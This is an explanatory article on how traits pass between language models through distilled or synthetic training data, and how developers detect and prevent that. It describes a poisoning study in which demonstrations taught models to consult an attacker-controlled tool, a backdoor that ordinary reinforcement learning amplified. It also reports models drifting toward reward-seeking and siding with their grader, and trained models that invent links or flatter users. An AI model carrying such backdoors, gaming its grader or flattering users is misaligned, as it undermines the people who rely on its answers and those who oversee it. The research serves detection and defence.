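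The stated false-positive rate can also be slightly wrong. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tests a different watermark, students trained on unmarked text set off the detector a little more often than the intended 1%. The paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold. Separately, Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings, which someone collecting training data could easily do.

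As watermarked text spreads across the web, models could absorb some of it without deliberate distillation. But if its effect on a model is undetectable when it makes up 10% of a finetuning set, the effect of scattered web pages is probably undetectable too.

### Accusations and false alarms

Companies that accused others of distilling their models in 2026 relied mostly on records of who had used their services. In February, before Claude's text carried a watermark, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traced 16 million suspicious exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, write that the industry links accounts through internet addresses, details of their requests and other traces in the provider's systems. They also cite press reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo, and that Google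 said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

Web data can't produce this kind of evidence by accident, since the records show that someone requested the answers. But they don't show what happened to the answers afterwards. A company might have used them to compare Claude with its own model, or to train an experimental model that it never released. Outsiders also can't check the records. Proof of distillation wouldn't by itself prove wrongdoing either. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but complains that the three companies broke its terms of service and evaded its regional restrictions.

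Tests on a model's answers could help show what happened after the data left the provider. They would be much less useful for screening large numbers of models with no other reason for suspicion. Suppose that 1% of candidate models really are distilled from a particular teacher, and that a test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 distilled ones and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of its alarms would be right:

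$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

If account records already indicated a 50% chance of distillation, the same alarm would be right 95% of the time. A lower false-positive rate also makes alarms more reliable. The best watermark result had a 79% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. At those rates, about 89% of alarms would be right even if only 1% of models were distilled.

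Repeating a test reduces random errors but not errors caused by shared data. If a model writes like ChatGPT because it trained on forum posts full of ChatGPT's answers, it will still write like ChatGPT on the next thousand prompts.

### Reading the trace in the weights

Someone with the weights can look inside the model. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which its authors call the Activation Difference Lens, requires the model before and after finetuning but none of the finetuning data. It has four steps:

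1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
2. At each of the five positions, average the difference in activity over all the texts.
3. Translate that difference into words, by inserting it into the model while it processes a prompt that asks it to repeat a token, and seeing which words the model then predicts.
4. Add a larger version of the difference to the finetuned model's activity while it answers everyday questions, and see what it writes about.

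To test whether these clues are useful, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of each model. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where a 2 roughly meant identifying the general topic and a 4 meant getting specific details right.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
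|---|---|---|
| The lens and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| The lens and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, without the lens | 39% | 1% |

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent identified this preference from the lens alone, although nobody could have seen it in the training data. In ten of the cases, the researchers compared the finetuned model with the version before any chat training, rather than the version from just before the finetuning, and the agent did about as well. This is useful because an investigator may not have the later version.

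But the lens depends on narrow finetuning data. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 containing false facts made the trace much weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B it disappeared. With 40,000 ordinary documents added, the agent's average grades were no longer above 2.

Broad chat training left little or no readable trace even without this dilution. This method would probably miss a quirk present in 2% of a large, varied finetuning set, especially if the quirk appeared only after a trigger that random web pages don't contain. The lens is therefore better suited to identifying what a model has specialized in than to finding an incidental quirk.

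### Searching preference data

A developer with the training data can try to trace a behavior to particular examples. This mostly failed for the habits in Olmo 3's SFT data, but Goodfire had more success with preference data. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor the preferred answer.

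Goodfire studied a problem in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. After SFT, the model refused to write a false rumor about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. To find the pairs responsible, the researchers wrote *h* for the average activity of the model before DPO as it read an answer, and calculated two differences:

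$$b = h(\text{answer after DPO}) - h(\text{answer before DPO}), \qquad d_i = h(\text{preferred}_i) - h(\text{rejected}_i)$$

They averaged *b* over 150 harmful requests on which the two versions behaved differently, then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely each *d*ᵢ matched the direction of this average. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the user made a crude or harmful request, often with detailed style instructions, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. In one, the user asked for a trading card showing a real football player in a humiliating scene.

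The researchers changed the data in three ways, repeated the DPO training, and tested the results on 120 harmful requests from a collection of real conversations:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the answers of the 4 worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

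Removing the pairs did not lower scores on mathematics or instruction following, but swapping the answers slightly lowered the mathematics score. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. The cheapest method also gave the largest reduction at this number of pairs, but the other two did better when the researchers removed only a few.

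Preference data has two advantages here. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the topic's effect and leaves what the model learns from the pair. The behavior was also largely new at this stage of training, so the model had fewer chances to learn it elsewhere. Even so, removing 8% of the pairs left more than a third of the harmful answers. The result for the four worst models shows that a few of the models that write training data can cause much of a problem, but if the 20 models contributed equally, those four wrote a fifth of the data.

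This search requires knowing which behavior to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method for predicting unwanted behaviors before training. The method runs the preference data through the model and records which internal concepts are more active for the preferred answers and which for the rejected ones. It then predicts that DPO will strengthen the first group and weaken the second. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9).

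Most of the tests used the roughly 260,000 preference pairs from Olmo 3, and they turned up several surprises:

- **Weaker refusals.** Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests because the user had presented them as fiction, and models trained on them became more willing to do the same.
- **Invented links.** After training, the model gave more web links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of them were fake.
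- **Flattery about physics.** Overall, the model became no more flattering, but it began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics.
- **Fish.** One group of prompts asked for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers wrote the scene in detail, and the model learned to do so enthusiastically.

It's hard to imagine anyone writing a test for the last of these in advance.

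As a check, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in some of the training answers. A model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including unrelated ones. The method found the planted examples, and Goodfire could then remove the habit. Its fixes only partly reduced the accidental problems, which were invented links and flattery about physics. Goodfire also sells the analysis software. It plans to extend the method to supervised finetuning but has so far demonstrated it on preference data, so the method's accuracy on ordinary demonstrations is unknown.

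### Putting a hidden trait into words

Neither a person nor a language model can see a love of cats by reading lists of numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recover such a trait by searching for the instruction that best explains the data. If the teacher wrote its lists under the instruction *s*\*, then the expected loss of the same model under some other instruction *s* is

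$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The second term can't be negative, and it is zero when *s* is the teacher's own instruction. So with enough data, no other instruction should predict the lists better than the original. There are far too many possible sentences to try them all, so their method, SALVE, takes a shortcut:

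1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, and train only these vectors to make the model predict the lists well.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it describe the vectors in words.
3. Build up the description one sentence at a time. At each step, generate many possible next sentences and keep the four versions that best predict a sample of the data.

Eighteen of the 20 instructions recovered from number lists named the right animal. The lists came from Qwen2.5-7B teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and one recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When the researchers used the recovered instructions as system prompts, the model named the animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instructions and 5% under Qwen's default prompt. An older method that also asks the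 model to describe trained vectors did nearly as well, with 17 of 20. Seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal, and several produced gibberish.

SALVE also recovered traits that students had failed to learn. Two Llama 3 models hardly changed their favorite animals after standard training on their teachers' lists, but SALVE could still find the teachers' favorites in the data. The students did pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the part of the network that turns tokens into vectors. A data set can therefore carry a trait that appears under one training method but not another, so testing a single student isn't enough to show that the data is safe.

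The researchers then tried real preference data. From 740,000 pairs, they selected 25,000 whose preferred answers became relatively more likely when a small model was instructed to be extremely flattering. They selected a second set in the same way, using an instruction to be evil. The pairs looked unrelated to either trait, but training on them made five models more flattering or more malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs found an instruction from which another language model, acting as an auditor, could identify the trait. For random selections of pairs, SALVE almost always found generic instructions, so false alarms were rare.

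The recovered instructions can contain invented details, however. One of those for flattery contained a promise only to compliment the user, followed by the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". An investigator who didn't already know the trait might waste time following up on the invented detail. Hu and colleagues also built all these data sets to carry a trait. They report that SALVE can still find a trait after they mix in unrelated data, but a single instruction may capture only a data set's most prominent effect. In a large and varied data set, that effect is unlikely to be a rare quirk.

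## How long artifacts last and what prevents them

Most experiments so far ended soon after finetuning, but in practice developers usually go on to train the finetuned model with reinforcement learning, and may then use its answers to train another model. The goblin quirk, for example, returned in GPT-5.5.

### Traits that rise with the reward

A tic can spread during reinforcement learning even if the reward has nothing to do with it, as long as the answers containing it tend to score higher. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight *w* that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average level of a trait *s* changes by

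$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where Cov is the covariance and the bars mark averages. (The full equation has a second term, which is zero in this simple case.) For a tic that appears in a share *q* of answers, the covariance is *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference in average weight between answers with the tic and answers without it. If answers with the tic get 10% more weight, one round takes the tic from 2% to about 2.2%, or from 50% to about 52.4%. A rare tic therefore spreads slowly at first, even with a steady advantage.

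*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation to track traits during reinforcement learning. Its simplest experiment replaced the language model with a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality. Actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A teacher's "Wait, let me double-check" could spread the same way if answers containing it are right more often.

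*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait instead of suppressing the behavior afterwards. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments.

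Varied training can favor general habits over task-specific ones because general habits can gain from more of the updates. In a run of 1,000 updates on one task, both kinds of habit can gain from every update. If the run covers 50 tasks equally, each specific habit gains from only 20 updates, while a general habit can still gain from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking, the general habit of reasoning about what will score well, prevails even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. By the same logic, a verbal tic that fits any subject should spread more easily than one that fits only chemistry, though the toy model wasn't built to test that.

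The evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided with their grader more than earlier ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate this with Olmo 3 that found no such effect.

### When a minority format wins

The clearest experiment on inherited formats comes from Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text and on three sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format:

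| Dataset | Problems | Who wrote the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | Code |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Code, in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | Ordinary prose |

They then used reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets was answering almost entirely in TinyGSM's format before it had gone through the problems once, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. In nearly every mixture, one format took over and the others almost vanished.

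A less common format sometimes became dominant during reinforcement learning. One model was trained once on TinyGSM and four times on OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers followed OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% followed TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format overtook it. Answers in TinyGSM's format were more accurate, as the dominant format's were in most runs, so the Price equation predicts the direction of the change.

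The simple equation doesn't predict the result when the researchers repeated OpenMathInstruct1 eight times instead of four. The model started with about the same mix of formats, and TinyGSM's answers were again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower. The equation treats answers as independent, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so reinforcing one answer also changes the others. The size of the model mattered too. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets ended up answering mostly in prose, although prose had started as the rarest format.

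These mixtures also show that a model's output can reflect the proportions of its training data only loosely. Counting repeats, OpenMathInstruct1 supplied about 37% of the worked problems in the first mixture and 54% in the second, but its share of the model's answers before reinforcement learning hardly changed.

Features that don't affect correctness also became more uniform. TinyGSM's programs open with a comment that repeats the question. During reinforcement learning, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM included this comment more and more consistently, and went from using two styles of quotation mark around it to using one.

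A developer can limit this narrowing by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, TinyGSM-style answers still dominated but some prose answers remained, and accuracy on a single attempt was about the same. The stronger penalty also prevented a small loss in the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts.

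*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) studied a habit that was much rarer at the start than the format that began at 28%. Poisoned demonstrations taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled. After SFT, the attack succeeded 0% to 0.2% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than working alone. The attack's success rate rose to 40% to 98% on prompts like those in training, and to 13% to 30% on others.

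Going from 0.2% to 40% takes between eight and nine doublings of the odds. A developer who tested the model after SFT would probably have missed the habit, because at a rate of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 100 answers contains no examples of it. The tool's answers could also leave biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when the model didn't use the tool.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a rare habit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. In the setting with few rollouts per prompt, nine of ten runs learned to switch to the hammer when the training text showed that switch in one of every 23 decisions. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference for the key. A much rarer habit may have succeeded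 in Zhang's experiment because the tool there could always be right, while the hammer worked better only sometimes.

Reinforcement learning can make a habit from SFT dominant or eliminate it, depending on how often the habit appears in rollouts and how those rollouts score. If the habit doesn't affect the score, reinforcement learning doesn't steadily push it in either direction. By contrast, supervised training on students' own answers restored much of the mathematical ability they had lost by training on another model's chat.

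### Ten generations of owls

A student model that becomes a teacher can pass its quirks to another student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short answers that all named the owl, then had this teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers. After discarding every answer that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. Each student then wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy. They ran three such chains.

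The teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. First-generation students did so 55.6% of the time and tenth-generation students 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The decline slowed, with each generation keeping about 86% of the previous one's rate up to the fifth and about 93% after that. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero.

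The researchers also measured how far each student's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation still had about 57% of its teacher's shift. The decline fitted a power law in which each doubling of the chain's length reduces the remaining shift by only about 7%. If this trend continued, 45% of the shift would remain after 100 generations.

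All of the students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, though the internal shift was still there. Vo and colleagues then calculated the average difference between each of these students and the original model, and added that difference to the original model's activity:

| Model | Owl mentions, default system prompt | Owl mentions, empty system prompt |
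|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | 75% to 87% |
| Tenth-generation students | 21.1% | 0% |
| Original model plus the students' shift | 21.1% | 18.9% |

The students' own shift could therefore produce owls in a setting where the students themselves produced none. The same procedure produced no owls with a student from a chain that had never had the preference. So a model can retain a trait that doesn't appear in its answers, and a test under the wrong system prompt would miss it. It is not yet known whether a student that doesn't show the trait can pass it on.

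The decay rates may make the trait look more durable than it is. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers wrote about owls when asked for numbers. In a chain where the filter removed nearly all of the teacher's lists, the trait disappeared. The researchers had picked two of the three successful chains because many of their lists passed the filter. Every student also trained only on its predecessor's lists, with no clean data.

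Visible traits don't seem to grow along such chains either. Vo and colleagues cite an experiment by Roe and colleagues that also restarted from the original model in each round, but used ordinary text that showed the trait. The seven traits tested usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse.

### Model collapse is a different problem

Model collapse is the decline of a generative model over repeated rounds of training on model-written data. According to a survey by Xie and Hu (2026), *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, common patterns become too common, rare ones disappear, and the output grows more uniform. This can happen even if no teacher model has an unusual trait. It also differs from trait inheritance, which can take a single round and need not make the student model worse.

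The two can look alike when a tic takes over. According to the survey, the distribution in a loop with no human data eventually shrinks to a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its starting probability. A tic that starts in 2% of answers therefore has a 2% chance of eventually appearing in every answer and a 98% chance of vanishing. Its average frequency over many such loops stays at 2%, so random drift alone doesn't favor the tic.

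Drift is also slow when the training sets are large. If each generation trained on 10,000 fresh answers and matched their frequencies exactly, a tic would take about 2,000 generations to either disappear or spread to every answer. Sampling at a low temperature removes a rare tic much faster. At a temperature of 0.8, a tic that depends on a single yes-or-no choice would fall from 2% to about 0.8% in one generation and 0.2% in two.

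Human data changes the outcome. Let λ be the share of each training set that the previous model wrote, and suppose that the rest never contains the tic. If each round of training also multiplies a rare tic's rate by *g*, then

$$q_{t+1} \approx \lambda\, g\, q_t$$

If people write half the training data and training doesn't amplify the tic, the tic halves every generation. It persists only if λ*g* is at least 1, where λ is the share of the data written by the previous model and *g* is the factor by which training amplifies the tic each round. If the previous model writes a fifth of the data, training would have to amplify the tic at least fivefold every round. This assumes that nothing in the prompts predicts the tic.

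Studies in the survey likewise find that keeping real data in every round limits collapse, but they are less clear about how much real data is enough. Xie and Hu report both that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that synthetic data is safe below a limit that depends on the task.

### What each preventive measure requires

Fresh human data is expensive, and developers often want the teacher's skills without its quirks. Several measures try to separate the two:

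| Measure | What the developer must know beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting: request the trait during training | What the trait is, and which examples may carry it | An added instruction, which may become a trigger |
| Source tags: label each example with its origin | Who or what wrote each example | A label, which may become a trigger |
| Leaving out telltale tokens, or removing the trait's direction | What the trait is | Extra passes over the data, and access to token probabilities or internal activity |
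| Consensus decoding: combine models trained on different datasets | Which data came from which source, and that most sources lack the trait | Training and running several models |
| STIFLE: find what a teacher's datasets all have in common | That one teacher wrote several varied datasets | One finetuning run per dataset |

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. both proposed inoculation prompting in 2025. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the otherwise unchanged examples, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In one of Tan et al.'s tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model still answered in English, but it wrote in capitals.

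The surprise theory can explain this, because an instruction to speak Spanish makes the Spanish answers less surprising. Consistent with this theory, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best brought out a behavior before training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

But the model learns whatever it does learn with the instruction in its prompt. Misbehavior that seems gone can therefore return when a prompt resembles the training context, as Dubiński and colleagues found with diluted insecure code. Clarke and colleagues found the same risk for inoculation in their reward-hacking experiment, where misaligned answers were much more common under the grading prompt used in training than under an ordinary one.

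The method also requires someone to notice the trait and describe it in an instruction. For example, "Write like a literal translation from German" might work against translationese.

### Source tags

Developers can tag training examples by source without having to describe the quirk they want to prevent. The idea comes from machine translation, where developers often have plenty of text in the target language but few translated pairs. In back-translation, a second system translates that text into the source language, producing pairs with a machine-written source and a human-written target. In 2019, Caswell and colleagues put a special token at the start of each machine-written source sentence during training, and left it off the sentences people entered when using the system. Earlier work had found that adding noise to the machine-written sentences helped. Caswell and colleagues argued that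 the noise helped mainly by showing the model which sentences were synthetic, and found that a tag alone worked at least as well.

In a finetuning set for a chat model, the machine-written part is usually the answer, so the tag has to go in the prompt. It could be as simple as "source: teacher model". The proportional baseline then applies separately to tagged and untagged answers. If half of the tagged answers open with "Great question!" and none of the untagged ones do, a model that fits the data exactly will never open an answer with that phrase when the tag is absent.

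The "mode A" and "mode B" tags confined the damage to mathematics in most student models, but not in a large Llama model with full finetuning. A tag that resembles an ordinary prompt probably gives little protection, because the goblin quirk spread much further from a generic assistant prompt than from a persona prompt.

If a quirk appears only when a tag is present, the tag is a trigger for it and therefore protects it from being removed by clean data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data even strengthened some of the quirks tied to a marker. A developer who tags a teacher model's answers and mixes them with similar clean ones is training in much the same way.

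The danger depends on who can supply the trigger. Users could type a phrase such as "source: teacher model", or include it in a document by accident. They can't type a reserved token if the software removes it from their messages, so that is a safer tag. Even then, the model may rely partly on some other feature that marks the same examples. Suppose that the teacher wrote all the chemistry answers and nothing else. The tag and the subject would predict the quirk equally well. In the ridge regression that Clarke and colleagues use, two such features share the trait in inverse proportion to their penalties, so if the penalty on the subject is ten times that on the tag, the subject still gets a share of

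$$\frac{1}{1 + 10} \approx 9\%$$

and some of the quirk will appear in untagged questions about chemistry. Adding untagged chemistry answers from another source would break the link between subject and quirk. Tags should therefore work best when several sources answer the same kinds of prompts, so that only the tag tells them apart.

### Outvoting the trait

If a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority carry a hidden trait, no single dataset has to determine the final answer. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Narang and colleagues use consensus decoding in this situation. To illustrate the principle, suppose five models are trained on data from five teachers. Asked for a favorite animal, one model gives "owl" a probability of 80% and the others give it 3%. The average is 18.4%, but the median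 is 3%, so a rule based on the median would ignore the outlier.

Combining the answers of several teacher models keeps a quirk out of the combined answer, but it doesn't stop any of the models from learning the quirk. It also fails if most of the teachers share the quirk, which could easily happen with stock phrases, since many chatbots use the same ones.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which all the data comes from one suspect teacher. Their method, STIFLE, relies on the idea that a hidden trait shifts the student in much the same way whatever the task, while useful skills vary from one task to the next. The steps are:

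1. Have the teacher write several datasets for different tasks.
2. Finetune a separate copy of the same base model on each one, and record how its parameters change.
3. Calculate the average change Δ̄ and the matrix *S* of variances and covariances across the datasets.
4. Estimate the trait's direction by dividing out the variation:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose there are four datasets and only two directions of change. The changes along the trait direction are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and the changes along the skill direction are 2, 2, 8 and 8. The average change is 1 along the trait direction and 5 along the skill direction, so it points mostly toward the skill. But the variances are 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill, and the two are uncorrelated, so dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill. The resulting estimate points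 almost entirely toward the trait.

To remove the trait from a student whose parameters changed by Δ, the developer subtracts some multiple α of the part of Δ that lies along this direction:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat{u}\rangle\,\hat{u}$$

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using teachers told to love a particular animal. The ten tasks included number lists, code, lists of names or minerals, and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and edited the student trained on the tenth. In the main tests, with owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the preference and kept the student's performance on its task.

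Much larger values of α helped to identify the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, the model brought up the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Above that range, its output became incoherent. A developer can therefore start without knowing the trait, but has to identify it before choosing how much to subtract, because that choice requires a test for the trait.

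The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. If every dataset required the same skill to the same degree, that skill could look like a trait. A teacher's ordinary style might also show up, which would help a developer who wanted to remove it. The tests used one small model, LoRA training and a teacher with the same instruction on every task, so they provide little evidence about how the method would handle a faint quirk in data from many sources.

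Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly across datasets is less of a threat because the student won't show it reliably. That argument doesn't cover traits that appear only in response to a trigger, and Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. If a teacher behaved oddly only in chemistry answers, one dataset in ten might contain the odd behavior. STIFLE would leave it in place as task-specific variation, and the student could still show it whenever someone asked about chemistry.
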